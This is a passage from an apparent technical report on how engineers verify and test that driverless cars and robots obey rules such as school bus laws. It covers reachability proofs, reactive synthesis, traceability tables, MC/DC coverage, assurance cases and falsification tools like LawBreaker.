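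The tools solve such problems by computing a region that contains every state the system could reach. If the region contains no unsafe states, no trace can break the rule. One tool, CORA, proved the cruise controller safe in about three seconds. The proof covers five seconds of driving, a range of starting speeds only 0.2 metres per second wide for each car, and one way for the car in front to slow down.

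The computed region is usually larger than the true one, and the excess can build up over time. For a spacecraft docking controller with two layers of 256 neurons, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the computed region grew too large to be useful and the tool returned "unknown".

### No formula for a school bus

The image queries above test whether a label stays the same, not whether it was correct. For the school bus rule, engineers would want to prove that perception reports a stopped school bus whenever there is one. They would first need to define, in terms of pixel values, which images show a school bus. A law can define a school bus by its use and equipment, but nobody can translate that definition into a formula over pixels that covers every angle, distance and kind of weather. Engineers train a network on examples because they lack such a formula, and if they had one, they could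 use it as the program.

The usual substitute is to take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's output. This helps against some kinds of interference, but it does not guarantee that the network will correctly identify a different bus, seen at dusk with mud on its lamps.

A more ambitious approach uses another network in place of the camera. One set of problems in Kaulen and colleagues' competition contains an image generator that draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tools check whether the estimate is close enough for every picture the generator can draw from inputs within given ranges. The best tools settled all 21 queries, proving nine and finding counterexamples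 to the other twelve. So tools can prove something about whether perception is right, but only for small pictures (at most 64 by 64 pixels), and only on the assumption that the generator draws whatever a real camera would see. Proving that assumption would again require the missing definition.

Luckcuck and colleagues accept this limit in their work on modular robots. They expect developers to test the learned components and reserve mathematical proof for parts such as the planner.

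### Features that are correct only on their own

Suppose one feature keeps a car stopped while a school bus has its warning lights on, and another moves the car forward to make room for an ambulance behind it. Engineers prove each feature correct by itself and install both. If an ambulance arrives while the car is waiting for a school bus, the two features conflict, and neither proof establishes which should take priority.

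This can happen even when the law is consistent. The statute might give a clear order of priority, but the code that chooses between features might implement it incorrectly. Features can also interfere less visibly, when one changes something another relies on, such as a timer or the list of objects the car is tracking. A conflict between features contributed to Waymo's school bus violations, as a later section explains.

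Proving all of a control program's properties together is much harder than proving each one separately. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, observe that people generally prove one property at a time, and that analysing several together can become very complex. A car with 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features and 19,600 groups of three. They propose using the individual proofs to choose simulation tests, by looking for situations in which two proved properties call for different actions. This seems a sensible way to combine proof and simulation, though the tests only sample the combined behaviour and do not prove it correct.

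### Proofs and what they assume

Every proof about a machine acting in the world includes assumptions like Jackson's E, the facts that hold whatever the machine does. Schwammberger and colleagues point out that people can often check these assumptions only outside the proof. Some may stop being true during operation. Quartey notes that a robot can make its own map wrong by moving an object. A later section covers monitors that can check for some broken assumptions while the machine runs.

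Aircraft collision avoidance shows how much can depend on a single assumption. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of possible collisions and advise them to climb or descend. Sasaki and colleagues' competition includes a version called VerticalCAS, which consists of nine small networks and issues new advice every second. In the test problem, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. The specification requires the two to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

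Pilots respond to advice with different accelerations, so the problem allows a range of responses. To simplify, CORA analysed two kinds of pilot: one who always chooses the middle of the range and one who always chooses the response that brings the aircraft closest together.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot responds in the middle of the range | Pilot responds in the worst way allowed |
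|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 | proved safe | violation found |
| 25.5 | violation found | violation found |
| 28.5 | violation found | violation found |

At 22.5 feet per second, both columns use the same networks and specification. They differ only in the assumption about the pilot, so whether the system is safe depends on that assumption.

Proofs about real code need fewer such assumptions when the program has little to do with the outside world. The best-known case is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), its developers verified the C code itself against an abstract specification, using software that checks every step of the proof. An operating system's core mainly manages the computer's own memory and programs, so its specification does not have to mention children, ice or flashing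 lamps.

One practical way to verify a whole robot is to split the proof into parts. Luckcuck and colleagues do this for robots built with the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework in which separate modules, called nodes, send each other messages. An engineer simplifies the network by hand, leaving out some nodes and merging others. Each remaining node then gets a contract, which states what the node may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs.

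For a driverless car, the perception node's contract might guarantee that the node reports any stopped school bus within half a second if the camera delivers clear images. The planner's contract might assume those reports and guarantee that the car waits. Because perception guarantees what the planner assumes, the engineer can use rules of inference to conclude that the car waits whenever the camera delivers clear images. Luckcuck and colleagues applied this method to a rover that inspects a nuclear storage site.

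The conclusion about the whole robot depends on every node meeting its contract. Developers can check each node by any suitable method, including ordinary testing, and need not formally link those checks to the contract. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the weakest evidence for any node. As a safeguard, a tool called VANDA turns the contracts into monitors that check the running system.

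### Generating the controller from the specification

Instead of writing a program and then trying to prove it correct, engineers can have software construct a controller from the specification. This is called reactive synthesis. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, study it for supervisors, the part of a robot's control program that decides which action to start next. Their specifications have this form:

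(assumptions about the environment) → (guarantees by the supervisor)

The software treats the formula as a game. The supervisor chooses an action, such as moving or grasping, and the environment determines whether the action succeeds. If the supervisor has a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does, the specification is "realizable" and the software outputs the strategy as a state machine, a chart of situations and the action to take in each. The strategy then needs no separate proof that it meets the specification.

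In one example from Conner and colleagues, a simulated robot has to fetch butter and bread from a kitchen and put them on a dining table. Any action may fail. If every attempt to move failed forever, no strategy could deliver anything, so the engineers have to make an assumption about failures, and a natural one is that repeated attempts eventually succeed. To express this, Conner and colleagues tried giving each action a flag that switches on when the robot attempts the action and switches off only when the action succeeds. The assumption was then, roughly, that no flag stays on forever without a success.

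This specification was realizable, but one of the resulting supervisors could get stuck. After certain events, it entered a loop of three states in which it repeatedly tried to put an item down and never tried to move. No move could then succeed, so the flag for moving stayed on forever, which made the assumption false. An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so the supervisor met its specification even though it could never leave the loop or finish the delivery.

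The synthesis software worked correctly. It looks for any strategy that makes the formula true, and one such strategy is to prevent the assumption from coming true. The same could happen with a traffic rule. A car whose specification was "if other drivers leave a gap, the car eventually merges" could satisfy it by stopping where no driver could ever leave it a gap.

Conner and colleagues use two checks against such traps. Before synthesis, an analysis looks for specifications that would let the supervisor make its own assumptions fail. A flagged specification can still produce a working supervisor, as one for a coffee machine did. After synthesis, a program they call an auditor searches the state machine for loops from which the goal cannot be reached. A confirmed trap stops the supervisor from being built. (The program examines a design, so it is not an audit in the sense used here.) The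 search is quick because their largest state machine had only 677 states.

They also found a better specification, which drops both the flags and the assumption. It requires the supervisor to guarantee that, again and again, either the robot reaches the goal or some action fails. With this version they obtained working supervisors in all six of their comparisons. The guarantee is weaker, but it is probably the most anyone can promise about a robot with an unreliable gripper. If the failures eventually stop, the robot reaches its goal, but a robot whose gripper fails forever also satisfies the specification, even if it never reaches the goal.

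Synthesis, like verification, scales poorly. For one version of the specification for a small drone flying through four gates, the software had not determined after 24 hours whether any strategy existed. A much faster computer took 16.6 hours. In real flights the drone sometimes lost track of its position, and the supervisor then followed the failure branch as designed. Conner and colleagues treat those flights as evidence about the physical system. Their proofs cover only the abstract strategy and assume that each part of the robot correctly reports whether its action succeeded.

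### Proofs written by AI

Much of the work in formal verification falls to experts who steer a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Language models have begun to take over this work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, to KeYmaera X, a prover for hybrid systems. The model proposes a proof, KeYmaera X runs it and reports where it fails, and the model summarizes the lessons so far before trying again.

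The five test problems included a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction that must stay within safe temperatures, and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X solved none of them with its existing automation, but solved all five with the language model, within eight runs and a budget of $24. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling system alone. A version that gave the model the full list of its past attempts instead of summaries solved only two problems. The team also had the model work out safe control rules, instead of only checking given ones, and it succeeded on four of the five problems.

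Other work applies AI to related tasks. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models produce certificates, which are mathematical objects that make a proof short, and automatic tools check them. A typical certificate is a quantity, similar to energy, that never increases as the machine moves, which shows that the machine stays within bounds. Certificates suit language models because they are hard to find and much easier to check. *PROVE-RT* (2026) uses language models to write proof scripts for real-time systems, where a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides a library of theorems establishing exactly when a certificate implies that a system is stable or safe, so software can repeat the check whenever the system changes.

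None of these proves that a robot's complete control program follows a written policy. Kabra and colleagues' theorems, for instance, are about equations that describe a train and its brakes, not the software on board. Someone would still have to show that the software matches those equations, the kind of work seL4's developers did for their operating system.

AI makes proofs much less work to write, and will probably reduce that work further as models improve. Letting a language model write them carries little risk, because the prover rejects any step that does not follow. But the prover cannot check whether the equations describe the world correctly. If the train's real brakes build up pressure more slowly than in the equations, the train will run past its stopping point even though the theorem is true. A language model could suggest better equations, but somebody would have to measure the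 brakes to find out whether those equations were right.

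## Linking each rule to the code, data and tests that carry it out

A proof or test result is of little use to an auditor who cannot tell which rule it concerns. Engineers on large projects therefore keep a record connecting each rule to the code and data that implement it and the tests that check it. *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) provides the definition of traceability still in common use, the "ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards (for example, from the school bus law to the code that holds the brakes) and backwards.

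Gotel and Finkelstein divide the life of a requirement into two periods. First, people argue about what they want and settle on a wording, which enters the specification. Engineers then turn that wording into designs, code and tests. In a year of focus groups, questionnaires and interviews with more than 100 practitioners, Gotel and Finkelstein found that most of the problems blamed on poor traceability came from missing records of the first period. The software tools of the time dealt mainly with the second period, and the people who would have had to write the missing records had little time to do so and gained little from them.

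Traffic law is easier to link to because statutes have numbered sections, but some choices in a formula don't come from the section it cites. For example, the words "or released" in formula (1′) are an engineer's interpretation of a point the Texas statute doesn't address. If the record links the formula only to section 545.066, a later auditor will probably mistake that interpretation for the law.

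### The chain in aviation software

The most explicit rules about traceability come from aviation. DO-178C is the main document by which regulators in the United States, Canada and Europe approve the software in aircraft. It does not apply to cars, but its chain of links suits them too:

system requirement ↔ high-level requirement ↔ low-level requirement ↔ source code

A system requirement applies to the whole aircraft, or here the whole car. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. The arrows point both ways because developers must be able to follow every link in either direction. Developers also link the requirements to test cases, and the test cases to results. How much evidence they must give the regulator depends on what a failure could do. Level A software, whose failure could be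 catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, while level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, must meet 26.

A software engineering handbook from NASA recommends a single table for both directions. Engineers fill it in from left to right as the project advances, and read it from right to left to find out why something exists. Here is an invented table for the system requirement that the car obey the Texas school bus law:

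| High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Source code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1. Stop before reaching the bus | L1. Plan a stop at least 5 metres short of the bus | `plan_stop` | T1, passed |
| H2. Stay stopped until released | L2. Hold the brakes until the bus moves or its signal goes off | `hold_brakes` | T2, passed |
| H2. Stay stopped until released | L3. Treat a wave from the bus driver as a release | `read_wave` | none |
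| none | none | `creep_forward` | none |

L3 has code but no linked test, so the developers have no recorded evidence that the car reads the bus driver's gestures correctly. This doesn't show that the car misreads them. The developers may not have written a test, or they may have written one and forgotten to link it. The auditor should ask for the test and treat L3 as unverified until they receive it. If the `read_wave` cell were also empty, the likely conclusion would be that nobody had implemented this part of the requirement.

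The last row has the opposite problem. The function `creep_forward` moves the car slowly forward after it has stood still for twenty seconds, and no requirement covers it. It might be left over from an earlier project, in which case the developers should delete it, or it might have a good purpose, such as clearing a blocked intersection. DO-178C allows for derived requirements, which arise during design and have no higher-level parent, but developers have to write them down. Once `creep_forward` has a written requirement, a reviewer can compare it with H2 and notice that the two conflict when the car has stopped for a school bus.

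### Coverage

The table records which test belongs to which requirement, but not how much of the code the tests run. Engineers measure that with coverage tools, which report the parts of a program that the tests have executed.

In aviation, engineers first write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests reach. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for the previous edition, DO-178B, gives two reasons for this order. Tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, and a tester who starts from the code tends to accept its output as correct. Any code that the requirements-based tests never reach needs an explanation. Measuring coverage would therefore probably reveal the function `creep_forward` even if nobody had entered it in the table.

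Statement coverage, the weakest common measure, requires only that each statement run at least once. Tests can achieve that and still miss an "or" that a programmer typed instead of an "and". Level A software must therefore meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a yes/no expression in the code, and its conditions are the simple yes/no terms within it. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

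Suppose a car may enter an intersection under this rule:

clear AND (green OR waved on)

The intersection must be clear, and either the light must be green or a police officer must be waving the car on. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* works through an expression of the same form, and its four tests translate as follows:

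| Test | Clear | Green | Waved on | Car should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the light, and the outcome changes, so the light affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the officer, and tests 2 and 4 for the clear intersection. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the software in five pieces of airliner equipment contained about 20,000 decisions. Four fifths had a single condition, but two decisions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

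The saving has a price, which a misplaced bracket shows. Suppose the programmer wrote:

(clear AND green) OR waved on

This car drives into an occupied intersection whenever an officer waves it on, yet it gives the right answer in all four tests, which achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Replacing the fourth test with one where the intersection is blocked, the light is red and the officer is waving would catch this error but miss the opposite one, (clear AND waved on) OR green. Running both versions of the fourth test catches both errors, so one test beyond the minimum is worth adding here.

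"Clear" also depends on distances and speeds, so it isn't really a yes/no condition. For conditions with a numerical limit, NASA recommends testing just below the limit, exactly at it and just above it. For L1, that might mean testing stops planned 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 metres from the bus.

Test coverage cannot reveal a rule that is missing from the requirements. Suppose the engineers overlooked the Texas statute's sentence about left-turn lanes and wrongly treated any road with a middle lane as two separate roadways. The tests come from the same requirements as the code, so they contain the same omission. They can all pass, execute every line and satisfy MC/DC, and the trace table can be complete. The car would still drive past buses on every road with a turning lane. To find the error, somebody has to compare the requirements with the statute, sentence by sentence. The error arose early in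 the requirement's life, where Gotel and Finkelstein found most of the problems.

### When a rule or the program changes

Links are most useful when something changes. As NASA notes in its handbook, engineers can follow them to find which designs, code and tests a new or altered requirement affects. Many requirements management tools automate part of this by marking every link to an edited item as "suspect" until a person has checked that the two linked items still match.

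If Texas amends its law so that drivers must wait five more seconds after the bus's signal goes off, an engineer edits H2, which makes its links to L2 and L3 suspect. L3 is about the driver's wave, so the engineer confirms that it needs no change. L2 needs new wording, which makes its links to `hold_brakes` and T2 suspect. The engineer changes the code, writes a new test for the five-second wait and runs it.

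`hold_brakes` may also keep the car still at red lights, so the engineer follows the links back from that function to find the other requirements that depend on it, then reruns their tests. Without those links, the engineer would have to rerun every test or guess which ones to rerun.

All of this depends on people keeping records up to date. Gotel and Finkelstein warned that even a well-structured record can be out of date, and found that practitioners relied on personal contact because some of the information they needed was always missing or old. Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined traceability in the files that medical device makers submit to the US Food and Drug Administration and found significant differences between what the guidelines prescribed and what the makers had filed.

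Language models can suggest missing links by comparing the wording of requirements with code and tests. In the study of Chinese traffic law described earlier, a small model linked legal provisions to road situations rather than to code. It missed few of the right links but added many wrong ones. Larger models may well do better. Reviewers have to spend some time rejecting wrong links, but missed links are harder to notice. A model that always finds some match could also link `creep_forward` to H1 because both concern movement near a bus, which would make the table look complete and hide its most important gap.

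### What engineers trace in a learned component

The source code column in the table above is almost useless for a learned component. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same order whatever the camera sees, and no line is specific to school buses. A single photograph can run nearly every line, so full code coverage is not evidence of thorough testing.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, acknowledged the problem in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. It observed that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level, and that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Engineers therefore trace the data and the learning process instead. For the part of the car that recognises school buses, the chain might look like this:

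| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Report a stopped school bus with flashing lamps within half a second, at up to 80 metres |
| Data requirement | Include buses at dusk, in rain, and with the stop arm switched off |
| Dataset version | Version 14 of the video clips, with the instructions given to the people who labelled them |
| Training run | Run 212, with its settings and the resulting file of numbers |
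| Test result | 3 buses missed out of 2,000, in clips that played no part in training |

The labelling instructions are worth auditing because they can act as a specification. If the instructions are to mark a bus as "stopped for children" only when its arm is out, the component will learn to ignore buses whose drivers have switched the arm off, and nobody could find that mistake by searching the code.

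An earlier EASA project with the company Daedalean arranged similar steps in a W-shaped diagram (EASA, 2021). In it, developers set requirements for the learned component, manage the data, train the model and verify the learning. They then convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and verify it again. The second check matters because the verification competition found that the same network can give slightly different answers on different machines. The auditor needs a link from the trained model file to the file on the vehicle, with evidence that the two behave alike.

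These links are weaker than links to code. A programmer can read `hold_brakes` and see that it holds the brakes, but a link from a data requirement to a training run shows only that the engineers supplied suitable examples. The component may still not have learned the rule, as the weak effect of rule-guided training on following distance showed. Evidence that a learned component follows a rule therefore comes mainly from the test results, in the last row of the table.

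Changes to the network also spread further than changes to code. An edit to `hold_brakes` doesn't alter `plan_stop`, but retraining the network with a thousand more clips of school buses may change all its numbers, including those it uses to recognise fire engines. The engineers can then no longer rely on any test result linked to the component, so they have to run all the tests again.

Regulators and standards bodies are still working out what to require. In November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance on AI, which adds reinforcement learning (training by reward) and systems that operate with no human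 present. The comment period closed in August. Two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, have worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, a provisional document on safety and AI in road vehicles that it may later turn into a full standard.

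EASA's guidance sets objectives and leaves the methods to developers. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), it offers only limited help with one of the harder steps, tracing from the conditions in which the whole aircraft will operate, through the conditions the learned part must handle, to the neural network itself. For the school bus, this step means deciding that "all Texas roads in daylight and darkness" requires clips at dusk, in rain and with the arm switched off. That list depends on what engineers know about buses, weather and cameras and can't be derived from the statute, so the record should include their reasons.

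### Which version of the rule was in force

An auditor can't tell a mistake in the specification from a fault in the software without knowing which version of the specification the software was built to. Suppose a car passed a stopped school bus on 3 March. Version 12 of the specification told the car to look for the stop arm, and version 13 corrected this to the visual signal. If the car's software was built to version 12, it may have done exactly what the specification required, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the specification. If it was built to version 13, the fault is more likely in the code or the learned components.

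Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, write about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or loading data. They propose that whenever a system allows or blocks an action, the record should identify the version of the specification, the clause that applied and the authority responsible for it. In their example of a program that advises doctors on doses, the specification names a clinical safety committee as its owner and requires two officials to approve each new version. By contrast, they say, the specifications of current AI agents are typically instructions that individual engineers change without review or version control.

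The record should include the authority so that someone can be held to account. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that accountability requires people to be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it, and for what purpose. Records of the system's operation show only how it worked. To explain why the car looked for the arm, somebody has to find the meeting or document in which a person chose that word.

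Kumar and Jha's argument is persuasive about versions, and cheap to follow. A car need not write the version beside each of its many decisions per second. It can record its software version once per journey, provided that the company keeps a list of which specification each software version was built to and which dataset and training run produced each learned component. (What else the car should record is the subject of a later section.)

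The demand that a system report which clause it applied is harder to meet. It suits the design that Kumar and Jha propose, in which a separate program checks each action against written rules before allowing it. A learned planner doesn't use written clauses to choose its actions, so it has none to report. Its builders can at most run a monitor alongside it that identifies the rule the car appears to be keeping or breaking. Kumar and Jha are building a prototype for agents that load data into warehouses, but they describe only its intended design and report no measurements, so the overhead of keeping such records in practice remains unknown.

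### Attaching evidence to a safety argument

A regulator who receives 5,000 linked test results still needs to know why they show that the car is safe. Developers in several industries explain this with an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe around school buses", into narrower claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Many developers draw the argument as a tree, with the evidence at the bottom.

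The evidence goes out of date whenever the software changes, and someone has to notice and replace it. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. An engineer writes each requirement by filling in a template, such as "when [event] occurs, [event] shall also be seen", and links it to the claim that the requirement is met and to a narrower claim about how it was checked. Software turns the template into a formal statement, and verification tools check that statement against a model of the robot's software. The result, whether a success or a failure, goes into the argument beneath the right claim. When the model changes, engineers run the process again and the new results replace the old ones.

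Yan and colleagues tried the method on a mail delivery robot, a controller for an industrial paint sprayer, an underwater vehicle and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. Generating the formal statements and inserting the results took less than 0.7 seconds in each case. Checking took longer, about 40 seconds for each of the eight offices that the mail robot serves. The tools check a model made of states and transitions, not the code that runs on the robot.

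### Complete tables and weak tests

A complete table shows that the links exist, but not that the car obeys the rule, because an engineer can link a requirement to a test that checks the wrong thing.

The mail robot is a good example. The claim at the top of its argument is that the robot delivers the mail. One danger is a flat battery, so Yan and colleagues set three requirements beneath the claim:

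- The probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each office.
- The robot makes more than eight moves on average before it runs out.
- There is at least one path on which it does not get stuck.

The tools can check all three requirements, and the links are complete. But a robot that always goes flat at one of the eight offices, with a one-in-eight chance for each, could still meet the first two. The third is met if just one possible path succeeds. The requirements may be good enough to demonstrate a method, but they give little reason to expect the mail to arrive. Yan and colleagues say that their method guarantees complete links, but that the strength of the argument also depends on whether the claims and requirements are adequate.

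The paint sprayer uses high voltage, which can ignite the paint, and one requirement is that the controller set the voltage to zero when its power supply is switched off. The formal check tests that the controller does nothing else first, but not that it actually sets the voltage to zero. A controller that froze at that moment, with the voltage still high, would pass. The method includes a separate check for freezing, but the paint sprayer's list of requirements did not use it.

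The table is still useful, even though the objection is right about what it proves, because people with good links find and fix faults more reliably. In an experiment by Mäder and Egyed (2015), 71 people changed source code, some with traceability links and some without. Those with links finished 24 per cent faster, and their solutions were 50 per cent more correct. Rempel and Mäder (2016) looked at 24 open-source projects and found fewer defects in components with more complete links. That result is weaker evidence, since careful teams probably keep better records and write better code.

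An auditor can also test the links by picking a few rules, following each to its tests, and reading the tests to see whether a car that broke the rule would fail them. A stricter method, called mutation testing, is to break the program on purpose and see whether the tests fail. If engineers disable `hold_brakes` in a copy of the software and T2 still passes, then T2 does not check L2, even if the table links them. Computers can make thousands of such small changes automatically. Learned components are harder to test this way, because retraining the network without the clips of buses at dusk may take days. Showing the existing network new clips of buses at dusk and counting how many it misses is usually faster.

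## Testing the system before release

The trace table in the last section links test T2 to the duty to stay stopped, but engineers still have to decide which buses, roads and weather T2 should include. They derive scenarios from each rule, choose whether to run them in simulation, on a test track or on the road, then run them and judge the results. They test again after every change to the system.

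### From a rule to scenarios

The premise of a formal rule is a good starting point for choosing test scenarios, because each of its terms can be true or false. For the Texas school bus rule, the car should meet a bus from behind and from the front, on a road with a left-turn lane (where it must stop) and on a separate roadway (where it need not). The stop arm should be out in some scenarios and switched off in others, and each of the three events that release the car needs its own scenario. The tests should also include scenarios where the rule does not apply, because a car that stopped for every parked bus and never set off again would pass all the others.

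Abstract scenarios leave some values open, such as the car's speed, the amount of rain and the distance at which the lamps come on. Chang and colleagues supply the scenarios for their driving benchmark in this form, using Scenic, a programming language for describing families of scenes.

Schwammberger and colleagues describe the choice of where to run tests as mainly a trade-off between coverage and realism. A physical test gives direct evidence about the real car, but only for the situations the testers set up. A simulator can run thousands of variations, including ones where a child steps into the road, and check many rules in the same run, but its results depend on how accurately it models the world. A sensible plan is to run every test in simulation, then repeat a selection on a track with a hired bus and a dummy child before driving on public roads.

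Software can do most of the work of judging whether a system followed its rules. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) turns rules from the UK Highway Code into database queries that run on recorded data. Some checks apply at every moment, while others apply at, before or after a reference moment, such as when a car crosses into a motorway exit lane. A query can then check whether the car's indicator was on for the preceding five seconds. The same queries work on data from a simulator or a real car's sensors.

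### Searching for a violation

Random values waste most of the runs, because most encounters with school buses are easy. Falsification is an automatic search for a scenario in which the system breaks the rule. It is guided by robustness, which is negative when a trace breaks the rule:

1. Engineers choose which values the search may change, and set a range for each.
2. The software runs a first batch of scenarios with random values and computes the robustness of each trace.
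3. It keeps the scenarios with the lowest robustness and makes new ones from them, by changing a value slightly or combining values from two scenarios.
4. It runs the new batch, and repeats until the robustness falls below zero or time runs out.
5. Engineers replay any violation to confirm it, and check that a competent driver could have avoided it.

In this invented search, the robustness is the distance in metres between the bus and the point where the car halts, and it is negative if the car halts too late:

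| Run | Distance when lamps come on | Road | Van hiding the bus | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 m | dry | no | 14 |
| 2 | 50 m | wet | no | 6 |
| 3 | 45 m | wet | yes | 1 |
| 4 | 40 m | wet | yes | −3 |

The car passes the first three runs, so a pass or fail result would give the search no direction. The falling robustness shows that wet roads and hidden buses are worth exploring further.

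Step 5 prevents unfair tests. A car travelling at 13 metres per second (about 29 miles per hour) that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop. If the bus's lamps come on when the car is 15 metres away, the car will pass the bus however good its program is. A search with no limits on the values it tries will find many such cases.

A search that finds nothing proves little, because the violation may lie in a part of the range that the search never reached.

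### LawBreaker and its successors

In *LawBreaker* (2022), Sun, Poskitt and colleagues applied this kind of search to traffic law. They tested two versions of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. They found 60 relevant rules in China's road traffic regulations and could express 57 of them in a language based on temporal logic. But they could test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings and traffic lights with arrows.

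A driver can break most laws in more than one way, and LawBreaker derives these ways from each law's formula. For example, a car can break a rule of the form G ((a or b) → c) by failing to do c when a holds or when b holds. The testable laws gave 82 possible violations. For each violation not yet found, LawBreaker keeps the scenario that has come closest to it and generates new scenarios from these. One search took 420 simulated runs.

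Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 laws, and version 5.0 broke 12 of those 14. The car also had an accident in 173 test cases, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep learning model in version 6.0 that made the car drive more aggressively. In one scenario the car rushed through a yellow light and crashed. In another it hesitated so long at a yellow light that it crossed on red.

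The guided search found slightly more violations than random testing did with the same number of scenarios. Of the 82 violations, it found on average almost five more in its best comparisons (25 against 20.25, for example) and 0.75 more in its worst (24.5 against 23.75).

The count of 14 comes with two caveats. On the vendor's advice, the team gave Apollo the true positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, so the tests did not cover perception. Some formulas also require what the law only permits. Chinese law allows a car that has crossed the stop line to continue when the light turns yellow, but the formula requires it to be moving within two time steps, so a car that waits there violates the formula but not that provision. Sun and colleagues list such cases separately, as inefficient driving.

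Newer tools find more violations and find them faster. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on 12,800 of LawBreaker's scenarios to compose new ones in which several vehicles interact. A language model scored each violation for severity and frequency, and the product of the two scores set the violation's weight. ROMAN made Apollo 8.0 violate all 81 formulas. At intersections of two-way roads, LawBreaker missed violations of eight formulas and a later tool called ABLE missed violations of three. ABLE produced no overtaking violation in ten hours. However, one of the five provisions that only ROMAN got Apollo to violate merely permits vehicles to continue on yellow.

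In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to read each traffic law and identify where on the road a car would break it. Their tool then ran a single search for laws that concern the same place, such as those on yellow and red lights at a stop line. It triggered violations of all ten laws tested, taking an average of 5.1 minutes per law. The best earlier tool triggered violations of nine, averaging 9.0 minutes per law.

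*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of unfair tests more systematically. Its software plans a dangerous move by another vehicle, such as cutting in, against the path the tested car would have taken undisturbed. It then tries to compute a safe response that begins only after the danger becomes observable, and rejects the scenario if there is none. Starting from written descriptions, the software produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could express. Learned planners failed more often on the new scenarios than on the ones the software had started from.

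None of these tools estimates how often a car would break the law on ordinary roads. ROMAN's scenarios at two-way intersections averaged 6.41 violations each, but only because the tool had searched for scenarios that cause violations.

### How many clean encounters are enough

To estimate a rate, testers need encounters that resemble a random sample of those the car will meet. Suppose the car breaks the rule in a fraction p of its encounters with stopped school buses, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

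(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean encounters, testers can conclude only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 clean encounters. If the car breaks the rule once, they need about 4,740 encounters in total.

Independence is a strong assumption. A thousand encounters with the same bus on the same street are worth far less than a thousand with different buses. The software must also stay the same, so strictly the count returns to zero with every new version. Starting again is rarely practical, and engineers usually rerun a library of old scenarios, including every one that ever produced a violation, and argue that the change could not have affected anything else. That argument is reasonable for a small edit to hand-written code but weak for a retrained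 network. (A later section describes a software release that introduced violations.)

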